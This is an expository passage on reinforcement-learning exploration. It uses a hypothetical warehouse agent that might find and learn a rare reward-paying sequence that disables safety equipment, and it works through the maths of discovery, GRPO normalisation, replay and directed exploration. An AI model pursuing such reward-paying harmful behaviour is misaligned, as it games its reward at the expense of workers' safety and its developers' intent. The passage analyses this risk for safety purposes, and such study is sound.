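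Now suppose the counter awards 1 point for each correct step up to the first mistake. A correct first step always earns at least 1 point, and a wrong one always earns 0. Five shifts are enough to find the correct first step, and 60 are enough to find the whole sequence. The result is the same if the counter awards all the points at the end of the shift. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar pair of examples to show that late rewards need not be hard to learn from. The original sequence is hard because getting 11 of the 12 steps right earns no more than getting none right.

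### How well this predicts real training

To test the idea, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 environments for which they worked out every state and transition. It contains 67 versions of Atari games, 55 levels from the computer-generated Procgen games and 33 small MiniGrid grid worlds. They checked whether acting greedily on the value of random play, with no further lookahead, was optimal, and whether PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps.

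| | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy on random play is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Greedy on random play is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments in the first row and 29% of those in the second. The property held in about two-thirds of all the environments, which is surprising because random play is so far from good play.

The effective horizon also ranked the environments by difficulty quite well. Its rank correlation with the number of steps PPO needed was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound. In the first 50 decisions of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN both solved it in under 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst-case formula gives about $10^{25}$ steps.

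The evidence on *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards without changing the best policy, is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid tasks and compared the predicted change in training time with the actual change. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, which is moderate at best, though they describe it as accurate. For DQN, a simpler measure based only on rewards within a fixed number of steps reached 0.70. Still, several older bounds do not depend on rewards, so they cannot predict any effect of shaping.

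The theory also covers pretrained policies, because the agent can use one in place of random play. For tasks whose only reward is for reaching a goal, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$H \le 1 + \log_A \frac{\ln(2T)}{p}$$

where $p$ is the lowest chance that the exploring policy reaches the goal from any point where the goal is still possible. If the bad sequence is again the only thing that pays, uniform choice puts this limit at 12.7. A pretrained policy that gives each correct step a probability of one half lowers it to about 6.5. In 82 BRIDGE environments, Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from policies trained on human play or on similar tasks, and they report that the effective horizon predicted the resulting change in training time accurately.

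BRIDGE is limited as evidence about larger systems. Its episodes have at most 200 decisions, because longer ones would produce too many situations to list. Calculating the effective horizon exactly requires this list, so the measure is more useful for explaining results than for forecasting them. The effective horizon also ignores generalisation, which separates the ordered chain from the shuffled one.

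### When the environment involves chance

In BRIDGE the same actions always have the same results, so a memorised list of actions is enough. Most real tasks require the agent to react to what happens. A follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), added "sticky" actions to the BRIDGE environments, with a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would repeat. In more than half of them, an agent could still get at least 95% of the best return by always choosing the action with the highest expected return if it acted randomly from then on.

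GORP cannot handle such environments, because it has to return to exactly the same situation many times. The new algorithm, SQIRL, instead trains a neural network to predict the return from random play and then adds a few steps of lookahead. It found an optimal policy in 85% of the environments where PPO and DQN both did, and in none where both failed. SQIRL failed in some environments where PPO or DQN succeeded, so the value of random play doesn't explain every success.

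Sticky actions can make a sequence harder or easier to reach. If the warehouse had sticky actions and the bad sequence required switching options at every step, an agent choosing uniformly at random would complete it once in 5.8 billion shifts instead of once in 244 million. If the sequence required the same option 12 times in a row, the agent would complete it once in about 119,000 shifts.

### Rewards along the way

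Intermediate rewards can greatly shorten the search. Suppose the counter gives a little extra reward after every third correct step of the bad sequence, and the agent keeps each block of three once it has found it. The agent then makes four searches in turn, each among $5^3 = 125$ possibilities. If it chooses uniformly on the steps it hasn't yet learned, it needs $4 \times 125 = 500$ shifts on average.

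| Extra reward after every | Average shifts needed |
|---|---|
| 12 steps (only at the end) | 244,140,625 |
| 6 steps | 31,250 |
| 4 steps | 1,875 |
| 3 steps | 500 |
| 1 step | 60 |

Every row has the same number of possible sequences, but intermediate rewards split one long search into much shorter ones, whose lengths add instead of multiplying. A single reward at the halfway point cuts the search by a factor of nearly 8,000. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. It implies that, with a reward every third step, no algorithm can be relied on to learn every such 12-step sequence in fewer than 248 episodes.

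Intermediate rewards also help an agent that doesn't choose uniformly. Under epsilon-greedy with $\epsilon = 0.1$, if all 12 steps go against the agent's preferences, finding the whole sequence at once takes about $2 \times 10^{20}$ episodes on average. With a reward every third step, it takes about 756,000, so a run of a million episodes would probably find it.

These figures assume that the agent retains a block after a single success. If it forgets the block, it has to find it again. Anything that raises the return slightly after the right three steps has the same effect as a reward the designers added on purpose.

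### Rewards that lead away

Early steps can also reduce the reward. Suppose each of the first three steps of the bad sequence lowers the shift's output by 0.1. For an agent that chooses at random, the chance of completing the other 11 steps adds about 0.000002 to the expected return from taking the first step. The loss of 0.1 is about 50,000 times larger, so training makes the step less likely, which is correct on the available evidence.

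If the probabilities of those three steps each fall from 0.2 to 0.001, the whole sequence becomes eight million times rarer. The reward of 100 would outweigh a penalty of 0.1 only for an agent that had already made seven correct choices, and training makes the agent less and less likely to get that far.

An attractive alternative, such as ordinary good work in the warehouse, makes a sequence harder to reach in the same way a penalty does. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' proofs, a single sequence earns 1 on its last step, but a different first action earns 3/4 immediately and nothing afterwards. An agent that acts greedily on the value of random play takes the 3/4 unless it looks ahead to the last step.

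Something similar may have happened in BRIDGE. In the first 20 decisions of the Atari game Wizard of Wor, the best possible score is 500, but PPO and DQN both typically ended at 100. GORP, which keeps choosing at random on every step it hasn't settled, reached 300 with the same 5 million steps. But GORP isn't reliably better. In the first 200 decisions of Breakout, where the best possible score is 60, PPO and DQN reached 14 and GORP only 4.

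Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the measure Dann and colleagues use for epsilon-greedy is extremely pessimistic for rewards of this kind. In their counterexample, always going left earns $T$ and always going right earns $T-1$. The effective horizon is 1, since a fresh agent can learn the better route step by step. But an agent that has already settled on going right has to change every step at once to earn more, so the bound of Dann and colleagues grows as $A^T$. On most benchmarks, the effective horizon better predicts how training from scratch goes. The pessimistic measure is probably more accurate for an agent that has already learned ordinary work and would have to abandon it.

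### Paths missing from the simulator

If step 7 of the bad sequence opens a control panel that the training simulator lacks, the sequence has probability zero in the simulator, whatever the intermediate rewards are. The real warehouse has the panel, so a policy that gives each of the 12 actions some probability can carry out the sequence there. If training continues in the real warehouse, the policy can receive the reward of 100 for the first time.

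## What one rare success does to the policy

Suppose the warehouse agent completes the bad sequence once and the counter records 100. The agent has found the sequence but hasn't learned it, because the sequence's probability under the policy stays tiny until an update raises it. Depending on the algorithm, the next update may multiply that probability by twenty thousand or raise it by 1%, or there may never be another update.

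### The wait for the first success

If a sequence has a constant probability $p$ in each episode, the first success takes $1/p$ episodes on average, but the wait varies a lot. A one-in-a-million sequence has a 5% chance of occurring in the first 51,000 episodes and a 5% chance of not occurring in the first 3 million. After any number of failures, the expected remaining wait is still $1/p$ episodes.

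An agent can shorten the wait by starting partway through. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ExTra* with language models that solve maths problems. When every attempt at a problem fails, their method picks a partial solution that the model wrote with little uncertainty and samples new endings for it. If the chance of success from that point is $q$, the expected number of attempts falls from $1/p$ to $1/q$. In the warehouse, an agent choosing uniformly would need an average of 15,625 shifts instead of 244 million if it could resume after six correct steps. But it would have to know which six steps to resume from, and the returns don't distinguish them. In the maths experiments, restarting alone raised a small model's average accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

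### How a rare behaviour becomes common

To follow the update, we can reduce the agent's options to two behaviours, the bad sequence with probability $p$ and ordinary work with probability $1-p$. A single adjustable number $z$, called a *logit*, sets the probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

If $\Delta$ is the difference in reward, the expected return is the return from ordinary work plus $p\Delta$. A policy-gradient algorithm with learning rate $\eta$ moves $z$ in proportion to the slope of the expected return:

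$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta\,\Delta\,p(1-p)$$

Here $t$ counts updates. Multiplying by $dp/dz$ gives the change in the probability itself:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The factor $p$ appears twice, once because only a fraction $p$ of the agent's episodes contain the behaviour, and again because a given change in the logit moves a small probability only slightly. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, derive the same form for a small policy-gradient problem. They show that supervised learning lacks one of the two factors, because its examples do not depend on what the policy already does.

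Solving the equation gives the time for the behaviour to go from a small starting probability $p_0$ to one half:

$$T = \frac{1}{\eta\Delta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right] \approx \frac{1}{\eta\,\Delta\,p_0}$$

The first doubling, from $p_0$ to $2p_0$, takes half of this time, and the second takes a quarter. After 90% of the time, a behaviour that started with a probability of one in a million has only reached one in 100,000. The average return would change very little for most of the run, then rise suddenly.

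The formula also shows how the size of the reward compares with the length of the sequence. The table uses a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting probability of one in a million.

| Case | Updates until the behaviour is common |
|---|---|
| Reward of 100, against 1 for ordinary work | 101,000 |
| Reward of 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Reward of 100, one more step with probability 0.2 | 505,000 |
| Reward of 100, one more step with probability 0.02 | 5 million |
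| Reward of 100, three more steps with probability 0.02 | 13 billion |

A larger reward shortens the time proportionally, but each additional precise step multiplies the time by a constant factor. Raising the reward from 100 to 10,000 would not quite make up for three more steps if each had a probability of 0.2. If each had a probability of 0.02, it would make up for one more step but not two.

Treating the whole sequence as one choice is a simplification. If each of the 12 steps had its own logit, one success would raise all of them and learning would be up to 12 times faster, but the growth would still depend on $p^2$.

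### One update, large or small

The equation describes the average effect of many successes, but a real run may contain only one. Suppose the algorithm subtracts the ordinary return of 1 from each return and averages the updates over a batch. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a single episode per batch, the success raises the logit by 9.9. This multiplies the odds by about 20,000, which raises the probability of a one-in-a-million sequence to about 2%. The agent would probably repeat the sequence within the next hundred episodes.

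With 1,000 episodes per batch, the same success raises the logit by 0.0099 and the odds by 1%. Doubling the odds takes about 70 successes, which at first occur about once every 1,000 batches. A run of a million episodes would have a 63% chance of finding the sequence at least once, but practically no chance of learning it.

### What normalised rewards do

So far the size of the reward has mattered. In many language-model training runs it matters much less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, report that PPO and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) dominate current training pipelines. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and gives each one an *advantage*, which sets how strongly the update pushes it up or down:

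$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose one response earns $\Delta$ more than the others, which all earn the same. It lies $\Delta(G-1)/G$ above the mean, and the standard deviation is $\Delta\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The reward difference cancels:

$$A = \frac{\Delta(G-1)/G}{\Delta\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

In a group of 16 warehouse shifts, the bad sequence gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87, and each ordinary shift gets about −0.26. These advantages would be the same whether the bad sequence earned 1.01 or a million. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for all-or-nothing rewards, in which each of $m$ successes in a group of $G$ gets $\sqrt{(G-m)/m}$. Two successes in 16 get about 2.65 each, and eight get 1 each.

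Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would give the bad sequence an advantage of about 93, so normalising weakens this push by a factor of 24. Normalising strengthens the push from a tiny improvement, provided the other returns are equal. If the returns from ordinary shifts differ by 0.1, a gain of 0.01 is lost among them, while a return of 100 still gets an advantage of nearly 3.87. That return also raises the standard deviation so much that a difference of 0.1 between two ordinary shifts shrinks to 0.004, and the group carries almost no information about ordinary work.

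*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) notes that the normalised advantage of a rare success scales as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which grows without limit as the success rate $p$ approaches zero. For a one-in-a-million behaviour the advantage would be 1,000, but reaching that would take a group of a million. In a group of 16, any success makes the measured success rate at least 1 in 16, so the advantage cannot exceed 3.87.

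The weight is just as large when the agent succeeds by luck. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) makes this point about language models that reach a right answer by chance instead of by reasoning. Training would reinforce a shift in which the agent made 12 unlikely choices by chance as strongly as one in which it carried out a plan.

### Groups without a success

If all the returns in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group does not change the policy. For all-or-nothing rewards, *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives the probability of this as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds and $G$ is the group size. With groups of 16, this probability rises quickly as success becomes rarer.

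| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of 16 that change the policy |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% |

In the last row, the first useful group arrives after 62,500 groups on average. Normalising makes the reward's size irrelevant, but the average wait is still proportional to $1/p$.

One response is to make every failed attempt less likely, even when the whole group fails. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* tested a rule that gives each success +1 and each failure −1. With small groups, accuracy reached 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for a variant of GRPO that only subtracts the group mean. Larger groups recovered much of the lost signal without the new rule.

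But penalizing failure does not show the model what would succeed. *R³L* (2026) argues that when failures dominate, the update mainly lowers the probability of common wrong answers and spreads the freed probability over everything else, so the model can lose useful habits along with its mistakes. In the warehouse, ordinary work does not even count as failure. A rule that rewarded every shift above some fixed standard would make ordinary work more likely each time and the bad sequence less likely.

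Some models do learn well from a low start. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles, with 16 responses per puzzle. It began with 2.5% of its answers correct and reached about 74% with GRPO. Rules that gave hard puzzles more weight reached about 80%. A second model started at 1.3% on school maths problems and also improved greatly. Still, 2.5% is far from rare in the sense that matters for the warehouse. If every puzzle had that success rate, a third of the groups would contain a success in the first round. (Whether language models learn tasks they never solved at first depends heavily on their pretraining.)

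### Learning from a handful of successes

Phan and colleagues used a simulation to separate finding a rare success from learning from it. Each problem was a series of decisions with 16 options, and the hard problems included four decisions on which the policy had no initial preference. The policy therefore had less than a 1 in 65,536 chance of reasoning through a hard problem correctly, and a run made only 1,536 ordinary attempts at hard problems. After training with GRPO, its accuracy was 99.1% on easy problems and 0.0% on hard ones.

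The policy was then given hints when it failed, and trained to produce the successful hinted answers without the hint. Accuracy on hard problems rose to 99.5%, with an average of only 7.4 such answers per run. Real training would need more of them, because the simulation used a very high learning rate and the same decisions recurred across problems. Even so, the policy could learn the hard decisions easily, and the obstacle for GRPO was finding them.

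Storing a success has a similar effect. An on-policy algorithm soon discards each trajectory, so the agent has to find the sequence again before it can learn more from it. An algorithm with *experience replay* trains on stored trajectories repeatedly. If it treats the stored sequence as a correct example and raises its log-probability, one factor of $p$ disappears from the equation, as in supervised learning. With a learning rate of 0.1, the sequence's probability then rises from one in a million to one half in about 150 updates, so a single chance success could be enough for the policy to learn it.

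*RLEP* (2025) does this for language models by adding stored successes to each fresh group and normalising the rewards together. A group of 16 ordinary shifts gives no signal, but adding one stored shift with a return of 100 gives that shift an advantage of 4. *ExGRPO* (2025) reports that replay helped a weaker model use early "lucky hits" on problems it rarely solved.

But stored trajectories go out of date because the policy keeps changing. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a method that discards old responses and favours those with large advantages among the rest. It beat both GRPO and simple replay on maths benchmarks at three model sizes. A rare success has the largest advantage possible in its group, so a rule like this would replay it often until it became too old.

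*Off-Context GRPO* (2026) points out that replay does not shorten the wait for the first success, because it only reuses what the policy has already sampled. The same paper describes *hindsight relabelling*, which treats a failed attempt as a success at whatever it did achieve. This lets the policy learn more from failures, but it only works on tasks where the goal can vary.

### Policies that have already committed

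The two-behaviour model leaves out competition from other behaviours. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shows that with several options, each option's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the policy's average reward). A policy that has nearly settled on one option can therefore get stuck on it, even if another option is better. Occasional bad choices lower the average reward, which gives that option a positive advantage, and because its probability is high, even a small advantage makes its logit grow quickly.

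Suppose the warehouse agent does ordinary work in 98% of shifts, sloppy work worth 0.5 in nearly all the rest, and the bad sequence in one shift in a million. Ordinary work earns 0.01 more than the average reward, and the bad sequence earns 99 more. Yet the logit for ordinary work grows about 98 times faster than the logit for the bad sequence, so the bad sequence becomes less likely. This happens even with exact rewards and no sampling error.

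A small difference in the starting policy can greatly change how long training takes. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) tested a policy choosing among three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, starting with 94% of the probability on the worst. When the best option started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When the best started at 1% and the second-best at 5%, the policy first moved towards the second-best option, and Mei and Osband report that it took over 7,000 updates to escape.

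Mei and colleagues also prove that this kind of learning always reaches the best option eventually. After $t$ updates, the shortfall in reward is at most $1/(c^2t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the best option ever has during training. If $c$ is one in a million, the bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after ten trillion updates, though actual learning may be faster. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs tasks with many steps where learning is that slow or slower, even with exact gradients and a favourable starting policy.

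A policy can commit to an action early in training. In a task where damage builds up over time, *Completion vs Optimality* (2026) found that eight training runs settled on maximum effort in the opening situation within about 1% of training. Two others avoided this, apparently because their first update happened to go in a different direction.

Sharing one network across tasks is another source of delay. Schaul and colleagues (2019) found that improving at one task could lower performance on another, which the agent then had to relearn from a very low probability. The resulting plateaus disappeared when the training data came from a uniformly random policy instead of the agent's own. But related tasks can also help. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows in theory that easier problems bring slightly harder ones within reach,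 provided the difficulty rises smoothly. A sudden jump produces a long plateau. The warehouse's bad sequence is such a jump, since no easier task rewards part of it.

Mei and Osband propose giving more weight to surprising actions that are better than average and less to surprising actions that are worse. In their simplest setting, the time to escape a bad start grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. Their method also recovered from bad starts faster than the standard policy gradient when training a neural network to classify handwritten digits. Once a batch contained the bad sequence, the method would strengthen the response to that sequence too.

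### When the first success is a catastrophe

All of this assumes that an update follows the success, which a catastrophe may prevent. With the safety equipment off, a fire could destroy the computers before the batch is complete, or the developers could notice the accident, stop the run and restore an earlier copy of the policy. The agent would then never learn to repeat the sequence, but the people on the warehouse floor would already have been hurt.

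In the two-response model of Phan and colleagues, the policy does not change until a group contains both a success and a failure. The first catastrophe therefore comes from a policy that has never been rewarded or penalized for one, so training has had no direct evidence with which to make the sequence less likely.

For a given $p$, the chance of at least one such accident depends only on the number of episodes, not on the learning rate, reward size or normalisation method. In the example with 1,000 episodes per batch, the agent would more likely than not carry out the sequence at least once, although it had practically no chance of learning it. In a real warehouse, that single episode would already be an accident, whereas in a simulator it would harm nobody and the danger would be that the agent learns to repeat it.

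## Exploration that seeks out the unfamiliar, and irreversible mistakes

The exploration rules described so far would find the warehouse's bad sequence only by chance. A directed agent keeps track of what it has not tried and deliberately tries it. This can cut a search of hundreds of millions of shifts to a few dozen, but it also leads the agent to seek out actions whose results it does not know, including some it cannot undo.

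### The deep-sea problem

A problem called *deep sea* shows how much learning time directed exploration can save. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a diver who starts in the top left corner of a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. Every move takes the diver down one row and either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner is equally likely to hold treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of $-1$. The diver reaches it only by moving right every time, and each right move on the way carries a penalty of $0.01/N$. The diver has two actions, and which one moves right varies from cell to cell, so there is no pattern to generalise from.

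Pressing buttons at random opens the chest about once in $2^N$ dives. With 50 rows, that is about once in 1.1 quadrillion dives. But a diver who goes right wherever the right button is known, and guesses elsewhere, needs at most $N$ dives. Each wrong guess reveals the buttons in one more cell on the path, so the diver never has to make the same guess twice.

| How the diver explores | Expected dives with $N$ rows | With 50 rows |
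|---|---|---|
| Always does what looks best | never learns | never learns |
| Explores only for immediate information | never learns | never learns |
| Adds chance to each choice | about $2^N$ | about 1.1 quadrillion |
| Assumes that the chest holds treasure | at most $N$ | at most 50 |
| Guesses before each dive what the chest holds | at most about $2N$ | at most about 100 |

A diver who always does what looks best avoids the chest, because treasure and bomb cancel out on average and the journey carries a penalty. Seeking immediate information doesn't help much, because once the diver knows the buttons in the first cell, pressing "right" there brings a small penalty and reveals nothing new about that cell. But it leads to cells where there is more to learn. Osband and colleagues use the term *deep exploration* for methods that take this later learning into account.

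### Optimism about untried actions

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-MAX*, turned optimism into a simple algorithm:

1. The agent starts with a model of the environment in which every action in every situation earns the highest possible reward.
2. It works out the best policy for that model and follows it.
3. It replaces the optimistic assumptions with what it observes.
4. It works out a new policy and carries on.

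If the agent receives as much reward as its model predicts, it is already doing well. If it receives less, it has found a part of the environment that the model had wrong, and it can correct the model. R-MAX therefore achieves near-optimal average reward in polynomial time. Kearns and Singh had proved polynomial bounds for a more complicated algorithm, E³, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002).

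In the warehouse, the result depends on what the designers enter as the highest possible reward. If they enter 100, the agent values untried actions above ordinary work, which is worth 1, so it keeps exploring. If they enter 1 because they don't know about the bad sequence, the agent has no reason to explore further once it has learned ordinary work, which already earns the assumed maximum.

*Upper confidence bounds* make the optimism depend on how much evidence the agent has. For a single repeated decision with rewards between 0 and 1, a standard rule picks the option with the highest value of

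$$\hat r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\hat r_a$ is the average reward from option $a$ so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $t$ is the total number of choices. Suppose that after 1,000 choices, one option has averaged 0.8 over 900 tries and another 0.3 over 10 tries. Their scores are about 0.92 and 1.48, so the agent picks the worse-looking option. If that option still averages 0.3 after 50 tries, its score drops to about 0.83 and the agent goes back to the better one.

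Epsilon-greedy would keep trying the bad option at the same rate forever. Under the confidence rule, the agent tries it less and less often but never stops completely, because $\ln t$ keeps growing. Algorithms such as UCRL2 extend the idea from single decisions to whole environments by acting on the most favourable model that the data still allow.

### Sampling a possible environment

*Posterior sampling* has the agent act on a random guess about its environment rather than an optimistic one. The agent starts with a *prior*, a probability for each environment it might be in, and updates these probabilities as it learns. Before each episode it draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, works out the best policy for that environment, and follows it to the end of the episode. In the deep sea example, half the draws contain treasure, and in those dives the diver goes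 right all the way, instead of making a new random choice at every step as it would with ordinary dithering.

How often such an agent looks for a jackpot depends on the probability it assigns to one existing. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the fact that, given the data so far, the sampled environment and the true one have the same probability distribution. If the warehouse agent assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to there being a sequence worth 100, about one in 1,000 of its sampled environments will contain one. An agent using R-MAX with the maximum set to 100 would instead look in every shift until it had ruled the sequence out.

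Researchers evaluate exploration by its *regret*, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) proved that the expected regret of posterior sampling grows at most as $\tau S\sqrt{AT}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Here $\tau$ is the episode length, $S$ the number of situations, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the total number of steps. This bound is an average over environments drawn from the prior, so the agent may still learn slowly in some hard environments, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026) reports that nobody has proved a worst-case bound for plain posterior sampling. An environment with a single large, hidden reward could easily be one of the hard cases, since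 a reasonable prior would give it very little probability.

Keeping probabilities for every possible environment is impractical for large problems. Osband and colleagues therefore add random noise to the recorded rewards and refit the agent's value estimates to the noisy data. The noise averages out for actions with many recorded attempts. When an action has few attempts, its estimate is sometimes much too high, so the agent tries it. The noise also carries over to the estimates for earlier actions that lead to that action, so the agent can explore deeply, taking several steps to reach something it has rarely tried.

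On deep-sea grids, learning time grew roughly as theory predicted, at $N^5$ for this method and $N^7$ for UCRL2. Both methods learned far more slowly than the ideal of $N$ but far faster than $2^N$. When the agent received features that suited the problem, learning time grew approximately as $N^2$.

Osband and colleagues also tested the idea with neural networks, on a cart that has to swing up a hanging pole and balance it. Each push carries a small penalty, and the reward comes only when the pole is upright and steady. DQN with epsilon-greedy exploration learned to stay still, which earns zero. An ensemble of 20 networks with the same architecture as the DQN, each trained on a different random sample of the data, learned a near-optimal policy.

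### Bonuses for novelty

A simpler approach is to reward the agent for visiting unfamiliar situations. A typical *count-based bonus* adds $\beta/\sqrt{n(s)}$ to the reward, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to situation $s$ and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus for the first visit is ten times the bonus for the hundredth. But in a game or a warehouse with cameras, the agent almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would be 1. *Pseudo-counts* solve this by using a model of past images to estimate how familiar a new one is. Osband and colleagues warn that this works well only if the images the model treats as similar are also similar for the task.

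*Random network distillation* gets a similar estimate from two neural networks. *HAC Explore* (2021) explains the procedure. One network, $\hat f$, has random weights that never change and turns each situation into an arbitrary code. The other, $f_\theta$, trains on the situations the agent visits and learns to predict the code. The bonus is proportional to its error:

$$b(s) \propto \lVert f_\theta(s) - \hat f(s) \rVert^2$$

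The predictor becomes accurate only on situations it has often been trained on, so the bonus is large where the agent has rarely been.

Novelty bonuses supply some of the intermediate rewards that a sparse environment lacks. If step 3 of the bad sequence opens a panel, the camera image changes and the agent earns a bonus, even though the counter shows nothing. The bonus makes the agent more likely to repeat those three steps until the open panel becomes familiar, and by then the agent may have found something new beyond it. The bonus formula does not account for danger, so an open safety panel and a fallen cardboard box earn the same bonus if they are equally unfamiliar.

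### Montezuma's Revenge and Go-Explore

For several years, researchers used *Montezuma's Revenge* as the main test of exploration because ordinary agents scored almost nothing. In 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, by Burda, Edwards and colleagues, reported an agent that played better than the average human without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state, and that occasionally completed the first level.

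Some of the apparent progress came from better agents rather than better bonuses. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) added several bonuses to the same modern agent, Rainbow. Epsilon-greedy did poorly, the bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points, and an older pseudo-count method reached 5,000, as good as the newer ones. The comparison was not quite fair to random network distillation, because it tested the bonus without other techniques that had been critical to the original result.

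Success in the deep sea did not carry over easily either. *Go-Explore* (2019) notes that Bootstrapped DQN, a neural-network version of randomised value functions, scored only 100. The paper suggests that *detachment* may largely explain this. In detachment, an agent explores partway down two corridors, uses up the novelty near the entrance to one, and then has no incentive to return to where it left off. A related problem is *derailment*, in which random exploratory actions knock the agent off course while it tries to return.

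Go-Explore avoids both problems by separating the return from the exploration:

1. The algorithm stores situations that differ in interesting ways from those already in its archive, along with how it reached them.
2. It picks a promising one and returns to it without exploring on the way.
3. It explores from there and adds what it finds to the archive.

It can then train a policy to carry out the best trajectory reliably. In the 50-row deep sea, an agent that returned to the 49th cell on the path would need two more correct choices instead of 50.

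*First return, then explore* (2020) reports that Go-Explore scored well above the human record of 1.2 million points. *HAC Explore* (2021) pointed out that random network distillation had not yet helped agents explore over long distances with continuous actions. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) changed the fixed network to produce random samples instead of a single code, to make the bonus more consistent.

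### The bad sequence under directed exploration

How much directed exploration helps in the warehouse depends on whether the agent can observe its progress. Suppose each correct step of the bad sequence leaves a visible trace, and the agent can tell when it has made a wrong choice and has nothing more to learn from that shift. With five options at each of the 12 steps, an agent that seeks out untested options makes at most four wrong choices per step. Each wrong choice uses up one shift, and one last shift completes the sequence, so the agent finds it within $12 \times 4 + 1 = 49$ shifts, and in 25 on average.

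Now suppose that nothing the agent observes distinguishes partial progress from no progress. It must search among all 244 million sequences. Even if it remembers its actions and never repeats a sequence, it needs about 122 million shifts on average to find the right one, and no algorithm can do better.

An agent that sees only the number of the current decision may do worse still. After five shifts, it could have tried all five options at each of the 12 decisions. By its counts, nothing would then be new, so its exploration bonus would fade even though it had tested only five of the 244 million possible sequences.

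| What the agent can observe | Shifts to find the sequence |
|---|---|
| Progress along the sequence | 25 on average, 49 at most |
| Only its own past actions | about 122 million on average |
| Nothing useful, with uniform choice | about 244 million on average |

An agent that seeks out the unfamiliar can therefore easily find behaviour that chance would almost never produce. Dangerous actions in a physical warehouse often leave traces, such as an open panel or a silent alarm. But many training runs use only undirected exploration rules, and Dabney and colleagues found that exploration bonuses lowered scores on many ordinary Atari games, which gives developers a reason not to use them everywhere.

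### Traps and the promise to try everything

*First return, then explore* describes an agent that learned to sacrifice lives in *Montezuma's Revenge* to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly, because losing a life carried no penalty. It then often reached the treasure room with no lives left, where a bug in the game prevented it from going on. The researchers had to end its episodes at the first death.

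In a game, the next episode undoes the damage. A *trap* is a situation that the agent cannot leave or undo, and many of the standard guarantees for reinforcement learning do not allow for it. For example, Q-learning, the method behind DQN, converges to the true value of every action under two textbook conditions. The agent must try every action in every situation infinitely often, and the size $\alpha_t$ of its $t$-th update for each pair must shrink at a suitable rate:

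$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$$

In the warehouse, trying everything includes repeatedly completing the first 11 steps of the bad sequence and then disabling the safety equipment. The guarantee therefore applies only if the agent causes, many times, the accident that the designers want to avoid. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a capable agent would not meet this condition. The guarantee also doesn't cover a run of a million episodes, which may never include the sequence.

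Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that much of the field assumes *ergodic* environments, in which a suitable policy can get from any situation to any other, so every mistake is recoverable. The regret bound for UCRL2 depends on this assumption. It grows as $DS\sqrt{AT}$, where $D$ is the longest average time needed to get from any situation to any other by the best route. If one situation is a trap with no route out, $D$ is infinite and the bound no longer limits regret.

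Resetting the environment after each episode restores the guarantee, because the episode length can then replace $D$. But restarting the software in a real warehouse does not repair damage to the building or heal anyone who was injured.

### Why an agent that explores enough destroys itself

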